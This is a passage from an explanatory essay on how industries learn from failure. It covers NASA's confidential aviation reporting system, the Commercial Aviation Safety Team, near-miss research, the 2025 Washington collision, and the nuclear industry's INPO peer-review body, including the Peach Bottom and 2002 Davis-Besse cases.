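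If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can deal with it, usually the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. In 2023, for example, an alert about a navigation beacon led FAA staff to discover that two of their charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern. Other reports described blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

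NASA cannot order any of these changes. It does not investigate the events, and its analysts may not contact other people to check what a reporter tells them. An alert is therefore weaker than an NTSB recommendation, which comes with evidence and a deadline for the Department of Transportation to reply. During its first quarter the system issued 130 alerts and received 108 replies. In 70 replies the recipient reported acting on the problem, but in 19 of these the work had begun before the alert arrived. The remaining 51 alerts, 39 percent of the total, may have prompted new actions, 20 of which recipients had completed.

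### Two million reports

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. The number of reports per year rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 107,879 in 2019, dropped to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. NASA said it had recently been receiving more than 10,000 reports in most months.

These numbers are a poor measure of danger because they also change with traffic, publicity and the ease of filing. Many airlines run their own reporting programmes under agreements with their pilots' unions and the FAA, and they can forward copies of the reports to NASA, which increases NASA's total even if no more incidents occurred. *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them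 as one.

The system also needs enough staff to read a growing number of reports. Connell said its funding had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports roughly tripled between that year and 2017. It had 28 full-time and part-time contract staff when she retired in 2018, and only about 7 percent of reports reached the public database. The system issued one alert for every 11 reports in its first three months, compared with one for every 246 in February 2026. Much of that decline may be harmless, since many reports now describe familiar problems or an event that others have also reported. But an important report is also harder to notice among 8,846 others than among the few hundred that arrived each month in 1976.

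The mix of reporters has changed as well. Air traffic controllers and their colleagues supplied 34 percent of a sample from the first quarter, while controllers supplied 3 percent of reports in February 2026. Controllers now have a separate programme for reporting to the FAA, which probably explains much of the fall. As a result, NASA's collection mainly covers what people see from the aircraft rather than from the tower.

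NASA says the system contributed to several major changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. Reynard thought it reasonable to believe that the reports had saved lives, but he accepted that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen. The stronger evidence is that people kept reporting for 50 years and that the reports exposed particular faults, which others then fixed. Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan set up similar aviation systems, and NASA also runs one for American railways. A reporting exchange for AI incidents is modeled on ASRS.

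### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

ASRS finds hazards but leaves others to decide which ones matter most. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which government and industry formed in the late 1990s, took on that job for airlines. Its members include the FAA, NASA, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions. Disasters again helped prompt its creation. In 1996 a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island killed 230. President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which in 1997 called for cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent within ten years, and the new team adopted the 80 percent target.

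The team began with past accidents, which specialists sorted into types, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground or losing control in the air. They listed everything that might have prevented each accident, then scored the possible remedies by how much risk each would remove and how practical it was. The team chose a set of "safety enhancements" from the list, and members agreed to carry them out, often without waiting for a regulation. Because the airlines had helped choose the measures, they had less reason to resist them than to resist an outside investigator's recommendations.

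As fatal accidents became rare, the team needed another source of information. From 2007 a separate programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, pooled data from airlines' flight recorders with reports from their staff. Analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, hold the data and remove the companies' identities. MITRE is a neutral host, as NASA was, but it protects airlines as well as individual pilots. The pooled data can show, for instance, that crews from many airlines receive ground-proximity warnings on the same approach, even though no single airline might see enough of them to notice a pattern. Such a search could have found the hazard on the approach to Dulles before Flight 514 crashed.

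The FAA reports that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the target. It attributes the fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The FAA is right to share the credit, because the causes overlap. Terrain warning systems were among the team's most valuable measures, but the NTSB had also recommended them and the FAA required them in a 2000 rule, so all three institutions can claim credit for the lives the systems saved.

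Fatal accidents are also so rare that one crash can change the result. In February 2009, just after the measurement period ended, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. The long-term improvement is real, but the team's contribution is as hard to isolate as the NTSB's.

### Do organisations learn without a disaster?

Researchers have tried to answer this question statistically, by testing whether an organisation has fewer failures after it has had more of some kind of experience. A typical model for airlines estimates the expected number of accidents at airline *i* in year *t* as

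exp(*aᵢ* + *b* × past experience + controls)

Here *aᵢ* stands for whatever makes one airline persistently safer or more dangerous than another, so the model mainly compares each airline with itself at other times. A negative *b* means accidents become less frequent as the experience accumulates. The result may still mislead, because an airline that has just had an unusually bad run will probably do better next year even if it changes nothing.

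Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) examined the accidents and incidents of American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had several different causes went on to have lower accident rates than airlines whose earlier ones had similar causes. The researchers' explanation is that varied causes make managers search more widely, while a run of similar events encourages a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in specialised airlines. Airlines with a broader range of operations seemed to learn more from other companies' experience and from general advances in technology.

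This is evidence for having a body that collects many kinds of small failure, because a single disaster has only one set of causes to learn from. It also suggests that the body should present its lessons differently to different companies.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found less support for gradual learning without major failures. They studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, and compared how each one's past successes and failures affected its later performance. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and the knowledge they gained from failures faded more slowly. They also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

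The study shows that organisations learn from visible failure, but not whether they need a catastrophe to do so. Rockets fail far more often than airliners, and most of those in the study carried no people. Losing a satellite is expensive, but it is not a disaster on the scale of a crash with hundreds of passengers. The study is therefore a weak defence for an industry that waits for large failures before it learns. It does give a reason to worry about any industry whose products mostly appear to work, since such an industry seems to learn little from its successes.

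The same near miss can look like a success or a failure. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley applied the same kind of model to data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. The researchers found no improvement after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger.

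Of the three studies, this one bears most directly on ASRS. It shows that organisations can learn from a near miss before anybody dies, but only if somebody recognises it as one. A reporting system can help, because an analyst who reads 50 accounts of the same harmless confusion may see a danger that no single crew saw. The study did not test whether ASRS or any other central system has that effect.

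### The near misses at Washington

The collision near Washington's National Airport in January 2025 showed that a danger can persist even when it is well documented. In March 2025 the NTSB reported how often helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there before the collision. From October 2021 to December 2024, 944,179 commercial flights arrived at or departed from the airport. On 15,214 occasions an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, or about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

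From 2011 to 2024, the crew of at least one airliner a month also received an alert from collision-avoidance equipment to climb or descend because of a nearby helicopter. In more than half of these encounters, the helicopter may have been flying above the limit for its route. Pilots had described close calls with helicopters at the airport in their reports to NASA. The FAA had years of evidence from several sources but did not move the helicopter route. A few weeks after the collision, the NTSB concluded that the airspace design posed an "intolerable risk".

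Part of the explanation is that the encounters looked normal. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which a helicopter pilot who reports seeing an airliner takes over responsibility for avoiding it. The usual minimum distances then no longer apply, so two aircraft could pass very close together without anyone breaking a rule. Each safe passage also seemed to confirm that the method worked. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines did not learn from near misses of this kind.

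People who saw the danger lacked the power to remove it. Controllers had raised concerns about the helicopter traffic, and witnesses at the board's public hearing said a working group at the tower had sought warnings on the helicopter charts but failed to get them. Changing the route would have affected the Army and other government operators. The relevant information was also scattered. Homendy told senators that the FAA and the Defense Department did not share information properly, and neither did the FAA's own offices, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. The ROTOR Act would create an FAA office to coordinate with the military and would strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

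More confidential reporting would probably not have solved this. Flight-tracking data already contained the 15,214 encounters, without anyone having to report them. The FAA lacked an office that regularly searched those data for helicopter conflicts and could force a decision about the route. After the collision, the agency began using machine learning to look for similar conflicts at other airports with mixed traffic. In spring 2025, it changed procedures at Las Vegas, where tour helicopters had been flying too close to airliners.

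## 1979 to 1989: the nuclear industry creates its own inspectorate

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Water escaped through it and pressure in the reactor's cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that helps control the pressure. The operators thought the rising level meant that the system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About 20 minutes passed before they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the mistake had no serious consequences.

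Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor near full power, and the leak lasted more than two hours. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. The company and the NRC had each investigated the Ohio incident, but neither told other plants what their operators should do in a similar one.

Several people had seen the danger. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had analysed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell, and his work reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, warned the company that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel, and urged it to send operators clear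 instructions. Some colleagues worried that his instructions would cause a different problem by filling the cooling system completely with water, and in August they asked another department to decide. That department still had not decided when the accident happened the following March.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the nuclear industry lacked "closure". People raised and studied safety problems, but often nobody resolved them or passed the lessons to those who needed them. After the Davis-Besse incident, experts knew what had happened and some understood why, but no one had the job of making sure operators elsewhere knew. Michelson later became the first head of the NRC's office for operating data, which took on part of that job.

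### Standards above the regulations

The commission also found that meeting the NRC's regulations was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. INPO already existed, and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

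INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. His successor, Zack Pate, wrote in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* (1986) that INPO had started with a small team of borrowed employees and by then had a staff of more than 400.

INPO's members elect its board from their own senior executives, and the board chooses its president and approves the dues. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) acknowledges that this arrangement is unusual, since the industry oversees INPO but has also given it authority to press individual companies to change. A council of outside advisers reviews INPO's work but does not control it. One might expect companies in this position to write easy standards for themselves.

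INPO's standards are broader than the NRC's rules and aim for better performance than those rules require. They can also be vague. In 1985, INPO's evaluators judged the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on whether managers monitored and assessed activities to improve "all aspects" of its operation. The wording comes from field notes that John Austin (1988), the president of the company running the plant, later sent to the NRC. A government inspector would find it hard to fine anyone for breaking such a broad rule. But people who have run a reactor can tell whether managers are meeting it, and INPO's method depends on their judgment.

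### Evaluations and grades

In the mid-1980s INPO evaluated each plant about every 15 months. By June 1986 it had completed 231 evaluations, according to Pate. INPO says a team of 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities, visits the plant. They watch people at work and see how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They also examine maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training.

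In peer review, experienced staff from other operators inspect a plant. These visitors know from daily experience what good work looks like, and a plant manager cannot easily dismiss their criticism as coming from people who have never run a reactor. The visitors also take ideas back to their own plants.

At the end of the visit the team meets the company's chief executive. INPO then writes a report on the plant's strengths and weaknesses. INPO does not tell the company how to meet a standard, but the company must explain how it will correct the weaknesses. The next team checks whether the corrections worked.

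A chief executive could still read a long report and remember mainly the praise. In 1983, INPO prepared indicators for every plant, including an overall assessment of its performance, for the annual chief executives' workshop. This assessment eventually became a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). INPO tells the chief executive the grade privately after each evaluation.

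*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees that draws on more than 100 interviews, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed all the chief executives the latest ratings, company by company. INPO's own account mentions only the private briefing. If Rees was right, the public could not see a company's grade but the other chief executives could, and they had the knowledge to understand a bad grade and a reason to resent it.

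### Event reports, training and insurance

INPO's programme for analysing events was the most direct answer to the failure after Davis-Besse. Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures and mistakes. INPO's analysts look for events that could happen elsewhere and warn the other members. For the most important events, they issue a report with recommendations, which every member must evaluate and act on as appropriate. Evaluation teams then check what each plant did. According to INPO, one team checking a plant's response found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure.

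The Kemeny Commission proposed that operators graduate from training institutions accredited by the government, but INPO set up its own accreditation programme, and the NRC supported it by postponing regulations on training. The industry had promised to submit 610 programmes by the end of 1986, and 190 of them had won accreditation by June of that year.

A separate board makes accreditation decisions. Five members sit at a time, and at most two may come from utilities. The board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required the NRC to issue binding training regulations, and the NRC issued them in 1993. It continued to accept INPO's accreditation as a way of complying, so the industry's accreditation decisions have legal consequences. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's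 strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026) that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation.

Insurance gives nuclear companies a financial interest in each other's INPO evaluations. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power during a long shutdown, so if one member has an expensive accident, the others help to pay for it. The members have authorised INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could affect whether it should insure a plant. GAO found that insurers covering nuclear companies' liability to the public did not receive the reports.

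If a company still does not respond, INPO's procedure allows its president to raise the matter with the company's chief executive and then with the board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007.

These steps work by telling more people about a plant's problems, starting with its chief executive, then other executives, an insurer and the company's own directors. Each of the others has some power over the chief executive that INPO lacks. None of the steps lets INPO fine a company or shut down a reactor.

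### Hostages of each other

Companies accepted all this because another serious accident, at any plant, could cost all of them their investments, which is what Rees's title refers to. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements for every nuclear plant and for a time stopped licensing new ones, even though most utilities had nothing to do with the accident. The Kemeny Commission warned that without fundamental changes the industry would lose the public's confidence and bring about the end of nuclear power.

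To protect itself, a company therefore had to run its own plants well and also needed the worst plant in the country to improve, but it had no authority over that plant. It could get some influence by paying for a body that could inspect everybody, though it had to accept inspection too. INPO likewise says the industry supported it because utilities recognized that the actions of one affect all the others. Place gave the same reason in 2026 for wanting to work with new reactor companies. Operators in other countries formed a world association in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. Some people now apply the same argument to AI developers.

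Rees called the result "communitarian regulation" and considered it a surprising success. The shared danger gave the companies a motive to police each other, but they also needed reliable information about who was falling behind. A company could quietly save money on its own plants while the others spent it on safety, since a careless company might go decades without an accident. INPO's grades made this harder to hide, and the meeting of chief executives let the companies that had spent the money confront those that hadn't.

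Pressure from the NRC also helped. The agency could fine a company or close its plant, and it was likely to write more rules if the industry failed to control itself. Rees thought much of INPO's influence depended on this threat. An executive who ignored INPO risked having the NRC discover the same problem. If a company had not reported a defect or violation that federal rules required it to report, INPO had to make sure the NRC learned of it.

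Utilities in the 1980s also did not compete for customers, since most had a monopoly in their own territory and state commissions set their prices. A Georgia utility could therefore show an Ohio plant how to avoid a costly shutdown without losing business to it. Price regulation also helped utilities pay for safety when the state let them recover the expense from their customers. The Kemeny Commission had urged state regulators to consider safety in these decisions.

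Some American utilities later had to compete with each other. INPO reported in 2007 that they still shared safety information, which its rules forbid members to use for commercial advantage. Competition evidently does not have to destroy such a system. But these companies had been sharing information for years before they became rivals, and keeping companies sharing is easier than persuading existing rivals to start.

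### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran and co-owned the Peach Bottom plant, resisted this pressure for years. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at the plant. They told the company that managers were unwilling to correct poor work, and that plant managers expected their superiors to overrule them if they tried to enforce high standards.

A year later, INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards of performance were "unacceptably low". *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the antinuclear campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says the evaluators identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance. Senior managers were so defensive at the meeting after the evaluation that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it.

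In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Similar mistakes had occurred at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them, even though the information it needed was available, unlike the instructions that never reached Three Mile Island. Pate went to Philadelphia to complain in person to Everett and the chief operating officer.

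The NRC was also losing patience. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 fine and criticised management's defensive attitude. INPO's evaluators returned in October, found some improvement, and raised the grade to a 4. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and tried to get the company to deal with it. When that failed, they told the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had been sleeping and had at times left the control room area unattended, according to Stello's report to its commissioners, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). On March 31, 1987, the agency ordered the company to shut the plant down, having found that the sleeping had gone on for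 at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. By that estimate, operators were already sleeping on shift around the time INPO raised the plant's grade. Pate's later account does not indicate that INPO knew.

Everett then asked INPO for help, and INPO assembled a panel of five industry advisers. Philadelphia Electric blamed the staff at Peach Bottom, while INPO and the panel blamed headquarters. In September the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consulting firm had found nothing wrong with the corporate organisation. The next day the firm's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier.

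By then Pate had begun speaking to the company's directors. He briefed them in August 1987 at the request of a special committee of the board. He said the recovery plan might persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants hadn't changed and any improvements probably wouldn't last. When the company presented its case in public in September, the NRC, too, did not accept that the problems lay mainly at the plant. INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again that month and gave it another 5. In October, Everett asked the INPO team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

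In December INPO asked to see the file from the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, but after Pate insisted, it let one INPO manager read the file, a stack of interview records about seven inches thick. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. This was more serious than anything the company had told INPO.

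On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote to the chairman of the board's committee, Robert Harrison. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he wrote, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He thought moving the same managers into new positions would change little, and hiring a single senior outsider would not be enough. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, to the plant's other owners and to the leaders of the NRC.

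Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29. He said the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management and listed changes already under way, including hiring 29 people from outside. He resigned as president five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Everett also left that year, and Joseph Paquette replaced him as chief executive.

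The NRC proposed a record $1.25 million fine against the company and smaller fines against 33 current and former operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). It did not vote to let the plant restart until April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power, repairs and its share of the fine (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

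### Whether INPO could have prevailed alone

INPO had identified the weakness in Peach Bottom's management more than two years before the shutdown. It gave the plant its lowest grade, made follow-up visits and appealed personally to the chief executive, but not enough changed. Everett should also have been under the peer pressure that Rees described throughout this period.

INPO had not used its strongest measures, though. Pate's chronology includes no approach to the board of directors before the shutdown, and the directors themselves asked for the August briefing. NEIL had arranged to receive the plant's evaluation reports in November 1984, but Pate recorded no action by the insurer. Private persuasion failed in this case, but it is unclear whether an early appeal to the board or a threat to the company's insurance would have worked. Even the insurance threat would have depended partly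 on the government, because the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property insurance.

The NRC's warnings and fines had not worked either. The order to close the plant, which only the NRC could issue, changed the company's position. The shutdown cost the company money every day, which gave the directors a strong reason to listen to INPO. But the shutdown alone did not make the company admit that its headquarters was at fault. INPO argued this point to the directors for five months, and the president resigned within weeks of Pate's letter. The NRC was pressing the same point and would not allow a restart until it was satisfied, so INPO can claim only part of the credit. INPO probably could not have forced the change in management without the NRC.

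Both organisations also depended on the six engineers from General Electric. Pate criticised the company for adding monitors outside the normal chain of command, because he thought they weakened the managers responsible. He believed that resentment of the engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right, but these outsiders exposed the sleeping after the managers had failed to stop it.

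### Confidential evaluations

The public did not know in January 1986 that INPO had given Peach Bottom its lowest grade. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential and expects members to do the same. This confidentiality protects the company, whereas NASA's aviation reporting system protects the person who files a report. NASA also publishes some reports with names removed, but INPO did not release even its general warnings about equipment.

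INPO's officials told GAO that publishing reports that list the ways a plant falls short of excellence would be counterproductive. They said staff would speak less openly to evaluators, and companies would start defending their reputations and aim only to meet the legal requirements. They also said INPO would come to resemble a regulator and might lose the cooperation it relies on.

These concerns are reasonable, but the people who live near a plant bear much of the risk, and they cannot see what the industry's own experts think of the plant or judge whether INPO is doing its job. The public had some warning about Peach Bottom because the NRC had publicly criticised and fined the company in 1986. Since that warning came from the regulator, it matters whether the regulator does its own work or leaves it to INPO.

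Two members of Congress asked GAO to investigate this. In 1991 it reported that it had found no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Since August 1990 the NRC had required its inspectors at each plant to read every INPO evaluation report but had forbidden them to keep copies. Inspectors could use the reports to decide where to look, but not as grounds for regulatory action, which required independent evidence.

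The NRC had relied more on INPO in the past. After Three Mile Island, it increased its special inspections of how plants were managed from three in fiscal 1979 to 10 in 1981. It then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive. But the NRC's inspections were partly meant to judge how effective INPO was, so cutting them also reduced the NRC's ability to check INPO.

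The NRC replaced these inspections in the mid-1980s, for a reason unrelated to INPO. One of its teams had examined Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984, and the plant later suffered a series of equipment failures and operator errors that disabled the system supplying water to its steam generators. The inspectors had concentrated on management and had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. The NRC's new inspections examined the equipment. INPO's evaluations also paid close attention to management, so the NRC's experience at Davis-Besse was a warning against relying on them too heavily.

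GAO also found that secrecy was reducing what the NRC told the public. The NRC published about 90 notices a year warning plants of possible safety problems. Over two years, it decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already alerted the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about incorrect settings on a type of relief valve when INPO sent out its own warning, so they dropped theirs.

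The plants still received the information, and the companies' public reports to the NRC contained much of the underlying detail. But the public could no longer see that experts considered the problem relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had covered the same problems. This would have added little to the NRC's work, since the 12 missing notices amounted to about 6 percent of the total.

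Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, tried to get INPO's event reports through the Freedom of Information Act. A federal court ruled against it in March 1990, partly on the ground that the NRC would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO. In 1992 the full appeals court in Washington upheld the result, holding that the government may withhold commercial information a company supplied voluntarily if the company would not normally make it public.

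## Since 1989: the nuclear record and the limits of peer review

Outsiders cannot read INPO's evaluations, but they can see how the plants have performed. In 1980 American reactors produced 56.3 percent of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year, according to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018), a compilation of official energy statistics. This ratio, the capacity factor, reached 93.4 percent in 2018, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The institute is a trade association with an interest in reporting good results, but it drew mainly on public data from INPO and the NRC.

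A reactor shuts itself down when its instruments detect a dangerous condition. Operators call this an automatic scram. Each scram costs money and subjects the plant to an abrupt change that can expose other faults. Operators can also shut a reactor down by hand, and NEI's count of "trips" includes both kinds of shutdown. The NRC sorts reactors into five categories by safety performance. It put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

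| Measure | Early | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 56.3% (1980) | 58.0% (1985) | 93.4% (2018) |
| Automatic scrams a year at the median plant | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) | 0 (2018) |
| Unplanned trips, all plants | 285 (1988) | 90 (1997) | 48 (2019) |
| Reactors in the NRC's best category | About 75% (2000) | 100% (end of 2019) | 95% (2025) |

Progress has slowed. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 trips from 2011 to mid-2026, including 19 in 2026. NEI's counts for 2011 to 2019 add up to 498, so if the two sources count the same way, there were about 44 trips a year from 2020 to 2025. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the average number of significant events a year had stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

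The capacity factor is a better measure of efficiency than of safety. Much of its rise came from shorter refuelling shutdowns, which take a third as long as they did in the 1990s, and from refuelling every 18 months instead of every 12. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably safer, but a company can also raise its capacity factor by keeping a reactor running when it should stop and look for a fault.

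To estimate the risk of a meltdown directly, NEI ran the NRC's computer models of six types of plant with older and newer data on equipment failures and on events that could start an accident. The calculated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. For one Westinghouse design, it fell from about once in 10,000 years of operation (9.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year) to about once in 69,000 (1.45 × 10⁻⁵ a year). American reactors have accumulated only around 4,500 years of operation since 1980, far too few to test such an estimate. The models also assume that every plant fully complies with the regulations, and in 2002 it emerged that one had fallen far short.

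### How much of this INPO explains

INPO and the NRC's tougher rules reached every American plant at about the same time, so nobody can compare plants that had one with plants that had the other. The NRC's backgrounder credits the agency's own changes, such as keeping at least two resident inspectors at each site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. It does not mention INPO. NEI credits both organisations, the utilities, and the NRC's later practice of focusing on the equipment that matters most to risk.

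Some improvement would probably have come anyway. The number of operable reactors rose from 57 in 1975 to 96 in 1985, so in the early 1980s many were new and their operators were still finding faults in design and construction. Later the country built very few reactors, and these early faults had less effect on the averages. Owners also closed several troubled plants in the 1990s, which improved the industry averages. NEI found that closures after 2000 had made little difference to the NRC's indicators, but it did not check the effect of earlier closures.

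Market reform may also explain some of the improvement. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to compete for customers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold and those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for general readers, Hausman suggested that a company selling power in a competitive market has its own interest in avoiding safety incidents. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites work by Davis and Wolfram that found dramatic gains in output at plants sold into competitive markets. Consolidation may account for part of these improvements, because the buyers often owned several plants and could spread good practice among them.

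INPO cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because both belonged to it. But most of the fall in shutdowns came before the sales. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reported that automatic scrams had dropped by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995. More than four-fifths of the decline in all trips from 1988 to 2019 had happened by 1997. The main remaining explanations for the early gains are INPO, the NRC and the maturing of the plants, whose effects are the hardest to separate.

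INPO's supporters can point to 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an E&E News article, reports that the research modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. It is almost certainly Humera Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and the industry, then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility.

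Such a simulation can show how a small improvement might grow. If a warning from INPO prevents a breakdown, the maintenance staff have more time to prevent the next one. But the result depends on how strongly the modeller assumes INPO's information affects a plant. The thesis therefore supports the claim that INPO could have had a large effect, but it cannot measure the actual effect, because that would require knowing how the same plants would have run without INPO.

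INPO probably helped. It worked directly on the mistakes and equipment failures that cause shutdowns, and shutdowns fell steeply in its first 15 years, though no one can reliably say how much of that decline was due to INPO.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose stuck valve in 1977 had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, shut down for refuelling on February 16, 2002. Inspectors found cracks in some of the nozzles that carry control rods into the reactor vessel. In early March, one of these nozzles moved while workers were repairing it, and they discovered a large cavity in the steel of the vessel's lid.

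Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Some of that water had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained there to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Engineers had added the lining to resist corrosion, not to contain the pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the top of the vessel, and the company later found that debris might have blocked the emergency cooling system.

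The corrosion had taken years and left plenty of evidence. In 2000, staff saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid and did not remove them all. Workers had to keep changing the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building because rust and boric acid clogged them. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid to make the lid easier to inspect and clean, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. The NRC had already asked plants in 1988 to guard against boric acid corrosion.

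The NRC nearly caught the problem. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the agency asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then settled for a shutdown in February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company expense. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

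INPO did not catch the problem either. By then it evaluated each plant roughly every two years, so its teams must have visited while the acid was corroding the lid. They could not have seen the lid while the reactor was running, but INPO specialised in judging managers, and the managers at Davis-Besse had tolerated clogged filters and put off a useful repair. FirstEnergy concluded in its own analysis that management had emphasised production and done the minimum that regulations required, which is the attitude INPO's standards were supposed to prevent. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer too.

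The case also shows a weakness in the argument from market incentives. A company that loses money whenever its reactor stops has a good reason to prevent breakdowns, but also a reason to delay an inspection that requires a shutdown.

The plant stayed closed for two years. In November 2002, INPO sent its members a report in its most serious category, asking them to examine their safety culture and look for abnormal conditions that staff had come to accept. It published principles for safety culture in 2004 and used them in its evaluations. These measures addressed managers' attitudes. The NRC also required physical checks, ordering regular inspections of reactor lids in 2003, and it added safety culture to its oversight programme in 2006.

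### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

INPO could influence only its members, but damage from a nuclear accident could cross borders. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. As at Three Mile Island, people elsewhere had known about the danger. Soviet specialists had discovered at another plant in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power in certain conditions, but the operators at Chernobyl had received no adequate warning.

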